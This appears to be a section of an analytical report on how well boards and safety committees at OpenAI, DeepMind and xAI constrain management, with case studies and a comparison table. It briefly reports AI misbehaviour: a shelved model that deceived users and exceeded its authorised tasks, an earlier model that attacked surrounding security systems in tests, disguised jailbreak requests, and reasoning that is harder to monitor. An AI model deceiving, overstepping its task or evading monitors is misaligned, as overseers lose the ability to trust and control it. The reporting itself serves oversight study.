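On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company credited civic leaders and its discussions with the two attorneys general for the decision. The attorneys general kept negotiating until October, when they obtained the settlement's promises on safety and control.

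The board formally made the decision to retreat, but its institution kept control mainly because of outside law. The directors had themselves proposed the plan that would have removed that control, and none is known to have opposed it. They changed course after talks with officials who could have taken them to court. Some directors may have had private doubts and used the attorneys general as an excuse to act on them, but even then they needed the outside pressure.

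The nonprofit kept its most important power, appointing the directors, by conceding most of what investors wanted. The new structure gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on their returns, and SoftBank paid in full by the end of 2025. Funding was less of an obstacle than the investors' conditions had suggested, and they seem to have cared more about the cap than about who chose the board.

### Where there was no charity to protect

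The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI's founders had set up a charity in 2015. Musk's own AI company, xAI, gave the public no such protection. He incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Nevada records show it had dropped that status by May 9, 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

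xAI announced a $6 billion fundraising less than three weeks after that date, but no document made public shows that investors asked for the change. It is also unclear whether the status had ever restrained the company. Fan and Nguyen include xAI among the companies whose unusual structures grew out of concern about AI safety, yet its structure gave no separate body the job of defending the mission. Musk controlled the company, and nobody else had both the power and the duty to object. An overseer cannot fail the four questions if the company never had one, but the case does show how little a public benefit label is worth by itself. A company can take it off with a filing that the public does not notice for a year.

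DeepMind's founders tried to create an independent overseer and failed. When Google bought the London AI laboratory in January 2014, it promised them an ethics board, but it never named the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had suggested a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, as DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

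Google refused to grant DeepMind independence, and it had a strong financial reason to keep control of a laboratory it had bought and was funding. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in that year's accounts. DeepMind could ask for independence but could not insist on it. Even if Google had agreed, independence might not have changed much, because DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers. OpenAI's directors had full legal control in 2023 but found that their company depended on Microsoft in the same way.

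If DeepMind had begun as a charity, Google could not have bought it so easily, and British charity regulators might have had a say in its future. The timing of a safeguard seems to matter a great deal. DeepMind's founders were still negotiating for safeguards years after selling the company, whereas OpenAI's founders created theirs before OpenAI was worth anything.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

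On September 28, 2026, the eve of its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*), the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported what it had done.

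This is the clearest public example of an AI company withholding a finished model for safety reasons. OpenAI had expected the model to run ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, within weeks, so withholding it deprived customers of an upgrade and gave competitors some time.

Withholding the model probably cost OpenAI only a modest amount, though. OpenAI had only just released the earlier Astra model, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision therefore seems to have delayed its next model by weeks, and OpenAI has not said how much revenue it gave up. Releasing the model could also have been expensive. After the Hugging Face break-in that summer, OpenAI would have found it very hard to defend another incident caused by a model that its own tests had found deceptive. Its financial interest therefore conflicted with safety less than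 it would have in a quieter year, when a company could expect to release such a model without consequences.

OpenAI has not said who made the decision, but the available evidence suggests that management did. Jain, who gave the explanation, is an executive, and management normally decides on releases. Neither Ray nor Kanchwala attributes the decision to the Safety and Security Committee. The lack of any announced veto by the committee is weaker evidence. OpenAI had some reason to publicize a veto, because two attorneys general were watching how the committee worked, but the two delays the committee had requested earlier became public only because its chair, Zico Kolter, had to testify in court.

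Alternatively, management may have shelved the model because it expected the committee to refuse. That would be a success for the committee, but nobody outside OpenAI could distinguish it from a decision management would have made anyway. Paul Christiano, who had joined the Foundation's board less than three weeks earlier, may have made a refusal more likely, but there is no evidence that he had any part in this decision.

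OpenAI made an arguably more important decision before releasing the previous Astra model. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, classed the model as OpenAI's first with a "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and then judged them sufficient.

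OpenAI published some evidence for that judgement. In a simulated hacking exercise based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when OpenAI removed its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a test set of forbidden hacking requests that people had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the hacking exercise, ran it and decided what result was good enough. *Path to Astra* presents the judgement as what "we believe" and does not mention the committee.

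OpenAI's pause in training that summer may have cost more than either delay, since the estimates for Anthropic suggested that pausing training can waste far more money than delaying a release. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI said that it paused "certain" training for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The company held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28.

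But OpenAI paused only after the break-in, even though its staff had noticed warning signs earlier. The summer's events are good evidence that OpenAI's management will give up some time and money when the danger is obvious and the public is watching, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a danger that only a few specialists can see.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Three days after OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both researchers, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang had managed safety programmes. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information.

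Each of the three described a different reason. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He said the only reason he was given, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, wrote, "Talking to METR was my job."

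Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. Korbak and colleagues add in their letter that she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

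OpenAI denies punishing the three fired safety researchers for speaking up. In an October 9 statement, the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

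Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish details about individual employees. The three have an obvious interest in describing their conduct as innocent, and Wang accepts that she opened a message she should not have seen. But OpenAI has not named any document that any of them improperly shared, and Korbak said the company put nothing in writing. According to the letter, staff were still developing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, which makes a serious breach harder to define.

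There is no direct evidence that money motivated the dismissals. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but this is his interpretation of the company's motive.

Management carried out the dismissals, so the question for the overseers is what they did next. On October 8 the three published their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. It asked OpenAI to:

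- keep its promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee;
- avoid developments that make advanced models harder to monitor;
- set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

None of the three bodies is known to have replied publicly. The company replied in its statement and memo that it agreed with the recommendations and would still bring in outside evaluators. The committee may have looked into the matter privately, and had good reason to, because the dismissals could affect how much it learns about the models it oversees.

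Korbak had investigated why the written reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor. Companies read this reasoning to catch models planning something they should not, and OpenAI relied on such monitoring as one of the safeguards for Astra's release. The committee had therefore lost an employee who could have told it how well that safeguard worked. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may have moved some of that work elsewhere, but each such change leaves a committee of part-time directors with fewer people to ask.

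According to the letter, Balesni had talked to board members and senior executives about his work on agreements between AI companies, and believed that they supported it. The letter also mentions rumours that a "board-level memo" had been shared, an accusation that nobody had put to the three. If directors knew about Balesni's work, they were in a good position to check whether he had stayed within the scope of his job. They have not disclosed whether they checked.

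OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. In April 2024 it dismissed the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said, as summarised in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, that he had written a memo about what he considered OpenAI's very poor security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He said that the company reprimanded him for this and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

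Aschenbrenner's account would be the more worrying of the two if it is accurate, because he had gone to the people whose job was to oversee the company. Even if important details are wrong, other employees could reasonably have concluded that writing to the board was risky. Korbak and colleagues warn of the same effect on remaining staff. An overseer can counter this effect only with a response that employees can see. The committee could have said in a short statement, without disclosing anything confidential, that it had read the investigation's findings and that staff could contact its members directly.

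SB 53 gives people in this position only partial protection. It covers reports of catastrophic dangers made to the authorities, a manager or certain colleagues, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. Regulators can also request the information directly. On October 14, six days after the letter, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

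### The cases compared

The table applies the four questions to these cases, to Altman's removal in 2023, and to the two delays Kolter described in court. "Overseer" here means a body inside the company's structure, such as a board or safety committee.

| Case | Who decided | Did money and safety conflict? | Did an overseer act? | Did the action hold? | Did the overseer keep its powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
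| DeepMind's bid for independence, ended 2021 | Google | Possibly | No independent overseer | – | – |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Partly | Yes | For four days | Yes, but most of the directors who acted left |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Management, after press reports | Yes | Not publicly | – | Yes |
| xAI's loss of benefit status, 2024 | xAI, under Musk's control | Unclear | No independent overseer | – | – |
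| OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, 2024–25 | The board, after talks with two attorneys general | Yes | It proposed the plan, then withdrew it | Yes | Yes |
| Two delays at OpenAI, before May 2026 | The safety committee | Unknown | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Probably management | Partly | Unknown | The model stayed unreleased | Yes |
| OpenAI's dismissals, 2026 | Management | Disputed | Not publicly | – | Yes |

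The table includes no case in which an overseer stopped something clearly very profitable and the decision lasted. The two delays come closest, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what they cost. The restructuring involved the largest and best-documented sums, and the pressure to protect the nonprofit's control in that case came from officials outside the company.

The table probably makes overseers look weaker than they are, because a dispute tends to become public when someone loses badly enough to complain, resign or sue. Suppose overseers had 40 serious disputes with management and won 30 of them. If a tenth of the wins and half of the losses became public, outsiders would know of three wins and five losses, and would conclude that overseers usually lose. A newspaper reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it, even though the decision reflects well on the company.

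Some failures also go unreported because they never lead to a dispute, as when a committee never learns that a test went wrong or a director decides that an objection is not worth the trouble. Anthropic's trust has no row in the table because it has never publicly opposed management.
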